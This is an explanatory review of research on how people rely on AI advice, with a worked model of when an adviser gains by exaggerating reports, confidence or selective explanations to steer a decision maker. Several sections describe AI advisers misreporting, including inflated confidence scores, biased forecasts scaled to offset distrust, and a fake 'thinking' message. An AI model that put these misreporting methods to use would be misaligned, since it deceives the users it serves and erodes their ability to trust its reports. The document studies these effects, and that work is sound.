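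| Study 3 | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment led people to ask for the AI's advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, decline to answer a little more often, and get more answers right. But they still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people who had the same payment rule and no AI. Under that rule, an average participant with the AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for one without it.

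People with access to the AI's advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. They were also much more confident. In Study 2, without payment, average confidence was 76 out of 100 for people with the AI and 30 for people without it.

In Study 4, the advice appeared on screen without people asking for it, and the share of questions they declined still fell, from 35% to 1% without payment and from 39% to 7% with payment.

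Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the collapse cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered these questions correctly, apart from the hardest one. Someone who has found chatbots reliable has fair reason to prefer their answer to "I don't know", and nobody has yet tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually right. The effect of payment is better evidence of carelessness. The advice was the same with and without money at stake, so people who did better when paid must have had doubts or knowledge that they would otherwise have ignored.

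### Assistants that are always wrong

Participants in the film experiments never learned how they had done. A user who sees an assistant fail repeatedly might stop listening to it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using psychology undergraduates and 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The students got about half right on their own.

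Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth it always argued against the student's own answer.

In Experiment 1, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of the students, the one that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. That last figure is high for an assistant that had been wrong all four times, but the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that chance alone would have produced about 40%.

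Experiment 2 was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The three assistants now persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of participants, so four wrong answers in a row had not made an assistant less persuasive.

Experiment 3, with 420 students, was a harder test of persuasion. The last question was one the student had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer after a conversation.

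| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students learned the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, most students whose assistant had a bad record stuck with what they knew, but two thirds of those whose assistant had been right four times gave up something they knew to follow its advice.

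Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. Among students who got only a one-line hint naming the supposed correct answer, 17% adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

Students who received feedback could also tell that the always-wrong assistant was unreliable without knowing why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest error as a cause at 5.7 and deliberate misdirection at 5.9. The right response depends on the cause, as it did for the two managers who both settled on 124, one because she doubted the adviser's accuracy and the other because she doubted its motives.

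### Automation bias and expertise

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated aid's recommendations without checking them enough. A typical case is a commission error, in which a person follows a recommendation despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, found that people made fewer such errors when they were held accountable for accuracy. Paying people for right answers had a similar effect in the film experiments.

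In medicine, people sometimes follow wrong AI advice, which is called automation bias, and sometimes ignore right advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Jussupow and colleagues (2021) in which wrong AI advice was more likely to mislead novices, while experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore right advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. The paper also describes a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues (2022), in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using the AI because its output took too much work to evaluate.

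A hospital that averaged across its staff could therefore find a moderate trust weight even if its juniors followed errors and its seniors rejected good advice. A campaign to raise trust would help the seniors but harm the juniors. Both studies concern tools from before ChatGPT, and neither shows how doctors respond to a system that can reply to their objections.

### Remedies aimed at the user

Most attempts to improve reliance change what the user sees or does before accepting advice. Raees and Papangelis report that these interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven of the 22 experiments, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

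Explanations are the most common remedy. In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised accuracy by about three percentage points. People followed right advice more often (74.6% with explanations, 69.9% without) but overrode wrong advice about as often, and Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped them tell the two apart. Some other studies report better decisions and others report negligible or even negative effects, according to *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag's meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants. The results may differ partly because an explanation helps only if the reader can check it. Work that Mishra and colleagues cite suggests that whether people can verify a claim predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation.

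*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that help, and Mishra and colleagues note that it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI Advice?* (2026), a review for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, likewise concludes that users need to engage with the advice and that doing so takes effort.

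Answering before seeing advice does not by itself prevent over-reliance. Participants answered first in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and over-reliance was still common enough to study. The students who were given the always-wrong assistant had also committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it. No group skipped that step, so the students might have done even worse without it, but many still abandoned answers they had been sure of.

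Another approach is to have the AI decline to answer when its advice would be of little use, which researchers call *abstention*. Wolczynski and colleagues studied how users react to abstention, using data from 455 people who each made eight personal-finance decisions. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. One group always received advice from the AI. The other group was first told that the AI made recommendations when it judged them beneficial, and then saw "No advice available" on two decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

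The effect of abstention depended on whether people considered themselves financially expert. Among people who did, abstention raised acceptance of those last recommendations from 38% to 53%. Among everyone else, acceptance was 73% without abstention and 68% with it, a difference that could be chance.

This does not show that abstention improves appropriate reliance. All the advice was sound, so the experiment could detect under-reliance but not over-reliance. The self-described experts might have become just as willing to accept bad advice. Also, on two earlier decisions, the AI recommended the other good option to the comparison group, even to people who had already chosen well. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from sparing experts the irritation of being needlessly contradicted.

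The researchers had also picked the two silent decisions at random, so the silences were not evidence about the quality of the remaining advice. The experts still became more receptive. A system that only claims to be selective might gain the same trust as one that withholds its weak advice.

### What a false report costs the adviser

How often people follow right and wrong advice affects what an adviser has reason to say. Suppose the adviser wants the city manager to hire an extra reviewer, whatever the workload, and in this round the right decision is not to hire. Suppose too that the city manager follows right advice 67.8% of the time and wrong advice 56.2% of the time, as participants in the used-car experiment did when given only the verdict.

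If the adviser honestly recommends against hiring, she follows the advice 67.8% of the time and hires in the other 32.2%. If it falsely recommends hiring, she hires 56.2% of the time. Lying therefore raises the adviser's chance of success by 24 percentage points. In general, the gain from lying about a yes-or-no decision is

gain = (rate of following right advice) + (rate of following wrong advice) − 1

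With the full display, people followed right advice 77.4% of the time and wrong advice 64.6% of the time, so a lie would raise a dishonest adviser's chance of success by 42 points, from 22.6% to 64.6%. The display made people more accurate when the AI made honest mistakes, but it would nearly double what a dishonest adviser gains from a lie. That gain would shrink if the manager were better at telling right advice from wrong. If the manager still followed right advice 77.4% of the time but followed wrong advice only 20% of the time, a lie would lower the adviser's chance of success from 22.6% to 20%.

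The calculation assumes that people follow a deliberate falsehood as often as an honest mistake. The conversations with GPT-4.5 suggest that whether they do depends on what they already know. In the first conversation, on a question the student felt confident about, the assistant persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions students felt least sure about, which are the kind people often take to an adviser, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

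An adviser that expects to be consulted again also has to consider its reputation, but only if the user finds out what was true. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant kept its full influence. When users did get feedback, habitual lying reduced the assistant's influence, but an occasional lie became more effective because its honest answers had built trust.

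## Why an adviser that wants a good decision may still misreport

An adviser can have reason to misreport even when its only aim is an accurate decision. If the city manager gives its reports too little weight, an honest report leaves her too close to her prior, and a more extreme one would move her to the right estimate.

A naive manager, who gives every report the same weight w, settles on μ0 + w(m − μ0). The most accurate decision that the adviser's reading allows is μ0 + w*(s − μ0). Setting the two equal and solving for the report gives

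m = μ0 + (w*/w)·(s − μ0)

In the grant example, the manager's prior is 100, the adviser's reading is 140 and the correct weight is 0.75, so the adviser wants her to decide on 130. If she gives the report a weight of 0.5, she moves only halfway from her prior to the report, so the adviser has to report 160. If she trusts the report fully, she adopts it as her decision, so the adviser's best report is 130. Reporting the actual reading of 140 is best only if her weight is already 0.75.

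| Trust weight | Best report | Reduction in expected squared error compared with honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 200 | 324 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 140 | 0 |
| 1 | 130 | 100 |

To use the formula, the adviser must know the decision maker's prior, her weight and the correct weight, and a mistake can greatly increase her error. An adviser that assumes her weight is 0.5 multiplies every report's distance from her prior by 1.5. If her real weight is 0.9, her estimate ends up at 154, and her expected squared error is 876 instead of the 336 she would get with honest reports. Exaggerating by this much gives her a lower expected error than honest reporting only if her real weight is below 0.6.

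Measured weights are rarely that precise. An adviser might tune its reports to a weight of 0.38, the lower of the two averages from the City Manager Game. If the manager's weight was really 0.65, the higher average, her expected squared error would rise from 316 to 754.

An adviser can know the average weight a decision maker gives its reports and still choose the wrong report. If she adopts advice completely 30% of the time and otherwise ignores it, her average weight is 0.3, and an adviser that looked only at that average would report 200. But the report affects her decision only when she adopts it completely, so the best report is 130. The adviser would exaggerate its reading when it should have toned it down.

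### Discounting the same advice twice

An adviser can also mislead a manager by sincerely giving her its best estimate. Suppose they have both seen the same past rounds, which point to 100, and the adviser also has a new reading of 140. It reports its best estimate, 130. If she mistakes this for a new reading and gives it the weight of 0.75 that a new reading deserves, she settles on 122.5. The adviser had already moved its estimate towards 100 to account for the past rounds, and she has adjusted for them a second time. Her expected squared error is 356, compared with 300 if she had settled on 130. With a weight of 0.5, she would settle on 115 and the error would be 525.

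The error comes from how she interprets the number. The adviser can correct it by explaining that the new data alone point to 140, or that 130 already accounts for the past rounds, so she shouldn't average it with her own forecast. Unlike exaggerating, explaining doesn't require the adviser to know how much weight she gives its report, and it still works when she knows why the adviser is doing it.

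### Confidence scores adjusted for the user

The same logic applies to stated confidence. If the manager gives evidence half weight on the log-odds scale, the adviser would have to claim a factor of 1,296 (36 squared) for a warning to have the effect of a factor of 36.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) ran an early test of such an adviser in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants chose between two answers about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, the income of a person in census data or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's answer on the same scale and could then move their own. The "AI" was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

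People changed their answers after seeing the AI's advice only about half the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore fitted one model of whether a person would change her answer and another of how far she would move it if she did. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would give the best final answers. The resulting change kept the AI's answer but displayed much higher confidence when the AI's confidence was low, which suggests that people tend to disregard hesitant advice.

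New participants then saw either the original or the altered confidence. In the United States, accuracy was higher with the altered confidence on nearly all the tasks. In Britain, where the researchers reused the settings fitted to Americans, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. Across both countries, the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

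Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, which also used photographs of American cities. Their 126 participants chose among three cities with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average confidence shown | Gain in accuracy after advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
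|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 30% | 83% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 28% | 73% |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 41% | 73% |

Overconfidence made people accept more wrong advice but did nothing to make them accept more right advice.

The likeliest reason for the conflict is that the two advisers differed in how much they had to offer. Exaggeration pushes people towards the AI's answer, which helps only as often as the AI is right and the person wrong. If their errors are independent, the accuracy figures in the two papers imply the following:

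| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Share of cases with exactly one of them right in which it is the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 64% | 90% | 84% |
| Cities, two options | 71% | 87% | 74% |
| Income | 70% | 78% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 73% | 78% | 57% |
| Cities, three options (Li and colleagues) | 65% | 70% | 56% |

Getting someone to switch at random helps five times out of six with the paintings, but only a little more than half the time in Li and colleagues' experiment. Vodrahalli and colleagues likewise found larger gains on the two tasks where the AI was most accurate. In their simulations, the benefit grew from 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points as the AI's accuracy rose from 75% to 85%.

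That may not be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm task looks much like the task in which exaggeration did harm. Vodrahalli and colleagues also fitted their adjustment to observed behaviour, whereas Li and colleagues moved the average by ten points regardless of their participants' weights. In terms of the formula, Li and colleagues applied a multiplier without checking that w was below w*.

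### Recommendations that people follow only in part

Some advice is a plan with several steps, and following only part of it can be worse than ignoring it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a decision maker who at each step follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what she has always done.

They suggest reading their main example as a doctor deciding whether to use a new treatment. The treatment brings a small early benefit and, with the right follow-up, then does as well as the old one. But the doctor isn't used to it, and her habitual next step would leave the patient permanently worse off. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the old practice is worth 0.50 and the new plan, followed throughout, is worth 0.55. If the doctor has an 80% chance of following the new plan at each step, it is worth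 only 0.38. The new plan beats the old practice only if she complies more than 95% of the time. Below that rate, the best recommendation is to carry on as before, even though the new treatment, followed throughout, is the best decision.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this loss has no limit. For any level of compliance short of perfect, and any amount of harm, there is a problem where recommending the ideal plan leads to a result at least that much worse than existing practice. An adviser that takes imperfect compliance into account avoids this, since it can always recommend existing practice.

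A field study by Sun and colleagues (2022) gives a practical example from Alibaba's warehouses, where workers often overrode the box sizes that an algorithm recommended. Changing the recommendation for orders that workers were likely to override cut overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

Adjusting a recommendation in this way doesn't have to deceive anyone. Suppose a doctor prescribes one pill a day because she doubts the patient would keep taking three, which would be a better treatment. She can explain her reason, and the prescription will work just as well. She would deceive the patient only if she said that one pill was the best treatment available. A report of 160 is different because it works only as long as the manager believes it is an honest reading.

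### The dispute over helpful exaggeration

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead the user, and they do not propose using it in practice. The objection to the method has several premises, some easier to answer than others.

One objection is that users never agreed to the adjustment. A defender can reply that the manager wants an accurate forecast and would have settled on 130 herself had she known how accurate the adviser was. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the adjustment as a nudge that helps people fully absorb a probability. But this defence holds only if her low weight is a mistake. She may be discounting the report because she knows something the adviser doesn't, or because the adviser's data overlap with hers, in which case the adviser is overriding a sound judgement. Asking for her consent would be better, but she would then have to refrain from undoing the correction.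 If she learns that the adviser multiplies distances by 1.5, she can work back from 160 to 140 and settle on 120, as she would have done with an honest report.

Users who find out that an adviser exaggerates won't necessarily discount its advice further. Suppose the manager records how outcomes compare with reports. When she hears 160, the true number averages 130, halfway between her prior and the report. Her weight of 0.5 was too low for honest reports but is right for exaggerated ones, so her records give her no reason to change it.

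That holds if she learns how reports relate to outcomes. If she instead grades the adviser by how far its reports miss, exaggeration makes it look less accurate than it is. When a manager starts with a weight of 0.3, the adviser multiplies distances by 2.5, and the average squared miss rises from 400 to 5,200. If she uses that figure as the adviser's noise in the formula for the correct weight, she cuts her weight to about 0.19. The adviser would then have to report 260 for the same reading of 140. A manager who starts at 0.5 stays there, because the calculation gives 0.5 again. If she starts below 0.5, each round of exaggeration leads her to discount the reports more.

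In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told new participants before the main task whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice questions. With the overconfident AI, 74% recognised the problem, compared with 26% in the first experiment. Over-reliance fell from 41% to 32%, but under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%, and the gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, hardly different from 7.2 in the first experiment. Participants also rated the AI as less accurate, although its accuracy had not changed, so they lost trust in its answers as well as its confidence scores.

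The hardest point to answer is that someone else may take the report literally. The manager may forward the 160 to a finance office that uses the AI's figures unchanged. If a reader fully trusts reports stretched by 1.5, her expected squared error is 1,200, the same as if she ignored the adviser. Software could show each reader a different figure and store the unadjusted one, but it would need the weight each reader gives the report, and two colleagues who compared screens would discover the adjustment.

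Li and colleagues add that an adviser with interests of its own could use the same technique to steer users into choices that harm them. A user who hears 160 cannot tell which kind of adviser she has.

### Disclosing less

An adviser can also change a decision by leaving out detail, without stating anything false. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) propose replacing a detailed AI score with a simpler message, such as whether the score is above 50%. The designer announces the rule in advance.

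Less information can sometimes lead to a better decision, as a hypothetical loan application shows. A loan officer approves a loan if she thinks repayment is more likely than not. From the application she puts the chance at 40%, and she averages this with the AI's score, giving each half weight. Suppose the score already reflects everything she knows, so she would do best to follow it. A score of 55% brings her estimate to 47.5%, and she refuses a loan that she should approve. If she hears only that the score is above 50%, and such scores average 75%, her estimate is 57.5% and she approves. The vague message helps because it groups borderline cases with clear ones, on which she would have followed the AI anyway.

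Reporting only "above 50%" doesn't help every loan officer. An officer who starts at 20% moves only to 47.5% when she hears it, so she refuses every loan. An exact score above 80% would have persuaded her.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the idea on 150 professional loan specialists, who earned a bonus for each correct decision on simplified versions of real applications. Those who learned only whether the AI's score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. Thresholds of 30% and 70% did worse. According to the paper's statistical model, choosing a threshold for each specialist could add another 2.5 points. But the adviser would then have to predict how each specialist responds, as it must when it exaggerates.

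This approach avoids much of the objection about honesty. "Above 50%" is true for the loan officer and for anyone she forwards it to, and she knows that the system is withholding the exact score. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let participants choose, more than half chose a binary signal or no AI over the full score.

Whether less detail improves decisions depends on what the person knows. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x), the chance that people classify a statement correctly after learning that the AI gives it a probability x of being true. If a message merges two equally common scores, people's accuracy is V at the midpoint, compared with the average of V at the two scores if they see the exact scores. The estimated curve bent upwards (convex), so the average was higher and exact scores were better whenever a person made the decision.

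The loan specialists knew nothing useful beyond the AI's score, so a clear instruction was all they needed. The fact-checkers had useful knowledge of their own, and an exact score helped them judge when to rely on the AI. A three-level signal worked about as well as the exact probability. But Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the two-way signal would again be best if the aim were to get people to follow the AI. An operator that measures success by how often users comply would therefore choose a format that made the fact-checkers less accurate.

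A coarse message need not recommend a decision. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a provider that shares the cost of errors with a decision maker, who can pay to review a case more closely. The best advice focuses on the points where she would start or stop a review. One message can cover both scores that favor approval and scores that favor refusal, so she learns whether the case deserves a closer look but not which decision the AI's score supports.

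### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

The adviser can also change the reasons it gives while keeping its answer and confidence the same. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people each answer 30 questions with an AI assistant, learn the correct answer each time and then rate their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Among doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms, those with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at higher trust.

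The researchers then had the assistant explain why its answer might be right when trust was below 5, and why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test with a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and school science questions, this reduced rejection of right advice at low trust from 65% to 44%, and acceptance of wrong advice at high trust from 56% to 42%. Always giving supporting explanations worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

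When trust was low, Srinivasan and Thomason also deceived some users by showing a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. This did not improve the users' decisions. Making users with high trust wait ten seconds before they answered, which involved no deception, did reduce over-reliance.

Choosing reasons according to the user's trust is milder than inflating a number, because the reasons can all be genuine. In the language-model version, the arguments against an answer came from the minority of the model's own attempts that had reached the other answer. But users see a one-sided selection and don't know what triggered it. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. This disclosure might weaken the effect if users began to treat a counter-argument as a response to their level of trust and not as evidence about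 the answer.

A deployed assistant would also have to estimate its users' trust, because most people don't rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating it from the record of the interaction. The best had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust users reported, and none reliably identified when trust was low or high. An assistant that relied on such estimates would sometimes reassure people who already trusted it too much.

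## How an adviser with its own goal responds to distrust

An adviser that wants an accurate decision exaggerates only to make up for a weight that is too low. An adviser with its own goal has another reason to misreport. Suppose the city manager's forecasting system earns its operator more when she plans for 10 more applications than accuracy would justify. The adviser's bias, b, is then 10.

A naive manager still settles on μ0 + w(m − μ0), but the adviser now aims for μ0 + w*(s − μ0) + b. Setting the two equal and subtracting the reading from the report gives the distortion:

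m − s = (w*/w − 1)(s − μ0) + b/w

The first term is the correction an unbiased adviser would also make. The second is the bias divided by the trust weight w, because the manager acts on only a share w of whatever the adviser adds.

In the grant example, the prior is 100, the reading is 140 and the most accurate decision is 130, so the adviser wants 140.

| Trust weight | Correction for her weight | Added for the bias | Report | Decision |
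|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +10 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.75 | 0 | +13.3 | 153.3 | 140 |
| 0.5 | +20 | +20 | 180 | 140 |
| 0.25 | +80 | +40 | 260 | 140 |

If an adviser can exaggerate without limit or penalty, it responds to a lower fixed weight by exaggerating more. A manager who cuts the weight she gives its report from 0.5 to 0.25 gets a report 80 applications higher and makes the same decision. Her expected squared error is 400 at every weight above zero, which is the minimum of 300 plus the square of the adviser's bias. A weight of zero stops the adviser from influencing her decision, but raises her error to 1,200. She would do better to ignore the adviser only if its bias were larger than 30.

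The top row shows that an honest report can still produce a biased decision. When the manager has full trust, an unbiased adviser would lower the reading of 140 to 130 in its report, but the biased adviser reports 140. An auditor who compared this report with the reading would find no discrepancy.

A biased adviser can serve a distrustful manager better than an honest one, because the biased adviser adjusts its reports to offset the low weight she gives them. At a weight of 0.3, her expected squared error is 624 with the honest adviser and 400 with the biased one.

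These results depend on a manager who never asks why the report is so high, and on an adviser that knows how much weight she gives its report and faces no penalty for anything it says.

### Limits and costs that make distrust protective

The simplest protection is to cap the forecast. If the manager's form accepts no forecast above 200, a weight of 0.25 limits her decision to 100 + 0.25·100 = 125, so the adviser can't push it to 140. In the City Manager Game, each task card gave a feasible range for the forecast, which would have exposed the most extreme exaggerations. But a cap also loses information. At a weight of 0.25, this adviser reports 200 for every reading of 120 or more, so the manager chooses 125 whether the best decision is 115 or 160.

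A cost of misreporting works more gradually. Liu and Sinchaisri add a penalty to their model that grows with the square of the distance between the report and some benchmark. They suggest that it could represent effort, friction within an organisation or other penalties. Their full model includes a second source of advice. With a single source, and the honest reading as the benchmark, the adviser minimises

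(decision − target)² + κ(m − s)²

where κ sets how costly misreporting is. The effect of the bias is easiest to see when the reading equals the prior, because there is then nothing else to correct. Let both be 100, so that the adviser wants 110. A distortion of d moves the decision by wd, and the adviser minimises (wd − b)² + κd². The best distortion and the resulting shift in the decision are

d = wb/(w² + κ)

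shift = w²b/(w² + κ)

This is Liu and Sinchaisri's result for costly adjustment, in which the adviser starts from the report it would choose if lying were free and moves back towards the benchmark by a share κ/(w² + κ). With b = 10 and κ = 0.25, it gives:

| Trust weight | Distortion of the report | Shift in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |

The distortion is largest at w = √κ, which is 0.5 here. As trust falls from 1 to 0.5, the adviser exaggerates more to make up for its lost influence. Below 0.5, each unit of exaggeration moves the decision too little to be worthwhile, so the adviser exaggerates less. But the shift in the decision always shrinks as trust falls, so the size of a lie is a poor guide to its harm. The distortion is 8 at weights of both 0.25 and 1, but it shifts the manager's decision four times as far at a weight of 1.

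Distrust gives the decision maker very little protection when the penalty for lying is small. If κ is 0.01, reducing the weight from full trust to 0.25 lowers the shift only from 9.9 to 8.6.

Distrust also makes the manager lose information. With the grant example's variances, κ = 0.25 and a bias of 10, her expected squared error over all readings is 348 at a weight of 0.75 and 560 at 0.25. The error is larger at the lower weight because she ignores most of a good forecast to block most of a small bias. If the bias is 40, the errors are 1,067 and 620, so the lower weight is better.

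Uncertainty about the manager's weight limits how much the adviser distorts its report, just as a cost does. Suppose the reading is again 140 and her weight is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. If the adviser knew the weight was 0.5, it would report 180. Because it doesn't know the weight, its best report is 164, which leads to a decision of 116 or 148. The variance of the weight takes the place of κ in the formula for the distortion.

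The adviser's report also depends on the form her distrust takes. If she adopts its advice completely 30% of the time and otherwise ignores it, the adviser reports 140, the decision it wants. It would report the same if she adopted its advice only 10% of the time. Listening less often therefore reduces the adviser's influence without enlarging its lie, whereas moving a smaller distance toward each report gives it reason to lie by more to compensate.

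So far the adviser has wanted the manager to make a particular decision. An adviser that instead gains a fixed amount c for every extra application in her plan has no target to steer her back to when she trusts it less. Its best distortion is cw/(2κ), which falls in proportion to the weight w she gives its report. Whether distrust leads an adviser to exaggerate therefore depends on how its reward varies with the decision, as well as on the penalty for lying.

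### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Telling people that their adviser has a conflict of interest should lower the weight they give its advice. If the adviser knows about the disclosure, its response tests the model. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports such a test with human advisers and jars of coins.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down an estimate. They earned more for more accurate estimates. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator's estimate was more accurate. The other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these cases the estimator read about this incentive in a note in bold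 type.

Advisers with a conflict earned $1.00 if the estimate was up to a dollar too high, and the payment rose in shrinking steps to $5.50 for anything more than $5 too high. They paid no penalty for exaggerating, but they had little reason to push the estimate beyond that point, so their incentive resembled a bias of about $5.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
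|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. It also made the estimators less accurate, and their pay fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round (p = 0.052). They discounted the advice more, but not by a statistically significant amount, and not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

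Coin jars were an awkward test because nearly everyone underestimated their value, which averaged $18.16, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that used the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, which participants estimated more accurately. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. When advisers had a conflict of interest, their advice exceeded their private estimates by $31,351 without disclosure and $51,562 with it. This time, disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly more, but they still earned about a third less than without disclosure.

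The advisers seem to have more than made up for lost trust. In the coin study, undisclosed conflicts raised the advice by $3.68 over the accuracy group and the estimates by $2.60, so about 71% of the inflation reached the estimates. With disclosure, the increases were $7.68 and $3.93, so the share fell to 51%. Advisers could have offset this drop by increasing the inflation by about 40%, but they roughly doubled it. For the houses, the share fell from 59% to 51%. An increase of about 16% would have offset that drop, but advisers increased the inflation by 60%.

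In the model, an adviser that correctly anticipates a lower weight on its report never shifts the decision more as a result. Estimates were higher with disclosure in both experiments, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.19 and 0.23). If the differences are real, one explanation is that advisers overestimated how much the disclosure would lead people to discount their advice.

Another mechanism is *moral licence*, in which advisers who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may feel free to do so once the other person "has been warned". In the model's terms, disclosure would lower κ, the cost of lying, and a lower κ increases both the distortion and the shift. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore proposed both mechanisms in 2005 and examined them further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). The coin and house experiments alone cannot separate the two, because disclosure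 changes both the expected weight and the feeling of guilt.

Later evidence has weakened the broader theory of moral licensing, which holds that a good deed makes people feel entitled to a bad one. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, reran a random sample of published studies that could be repeated online, with two and a half times as many participants. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications. In 20% of the replications, people behaved consistently, for example by following one good deed with another. Moore co-authored both this replication study and the disclosure experiments. The replications make the licensing explanation less plausible but don't test it directly, because warning a listener is not quite the same as doing a good deed.

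To exaggerate strategically, an AI adviser needs only a reward that depends on the decision and some way of predicting how much weight the listener will give its report. For moral licence to explain the exaggeration, the AI would need something that works like guilt.

Researchers also disagree about how far the harm from disclosure extends beyond these experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that laboratory results are mixed, and that some studies suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Sanctions and norms would act like a higher κ, which the coin experiment set close to zero apart from conscience. But Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

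### Advisers who are ignored

Advisers can also exaggerate their confidence. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) studied how advisers adjust their stated confidence when a client prefers the other adviser, in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*. A client had to find which of two urns, one black and one white, held a coin, and began each round by choosing which of two advisers to follow. Both advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser named an urn and stated a confidence from 1 to 5, and everyone saw both answers and the result.

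In the main experiment, 119 people played an adviser, while a computer played the client and the rival. The advisers overstated their confidence overall, and did so more when the client had ignored them than when the client had chosen them (p = 0.002), though the difference was small (0.28 standard deviations). Confidence was highest when an adviser had recently outperformed the rival and the client had still chosen the rival. The same pattern appeared when people played all three roles.

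About a third of participants did the opposite and became more cautious when ignored. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about fear of negative evaluation were more likely to do this, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Averaging advisers' responses to distrust can therefore obscure opposite responses from individuals.

The direction of the main result agrees with b/w, but the reason must be different. An ignored adviser has a weight of zero in that round, so no report can change the client's decision, but extra confidence can win the client back in later rounds. Most of these advisers also had no stake in which urn the client opened. Online participants earned a bonus each time the client chose them, while those in the laboratory and the scanner received a fixed payment.

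### Paying for accuracy

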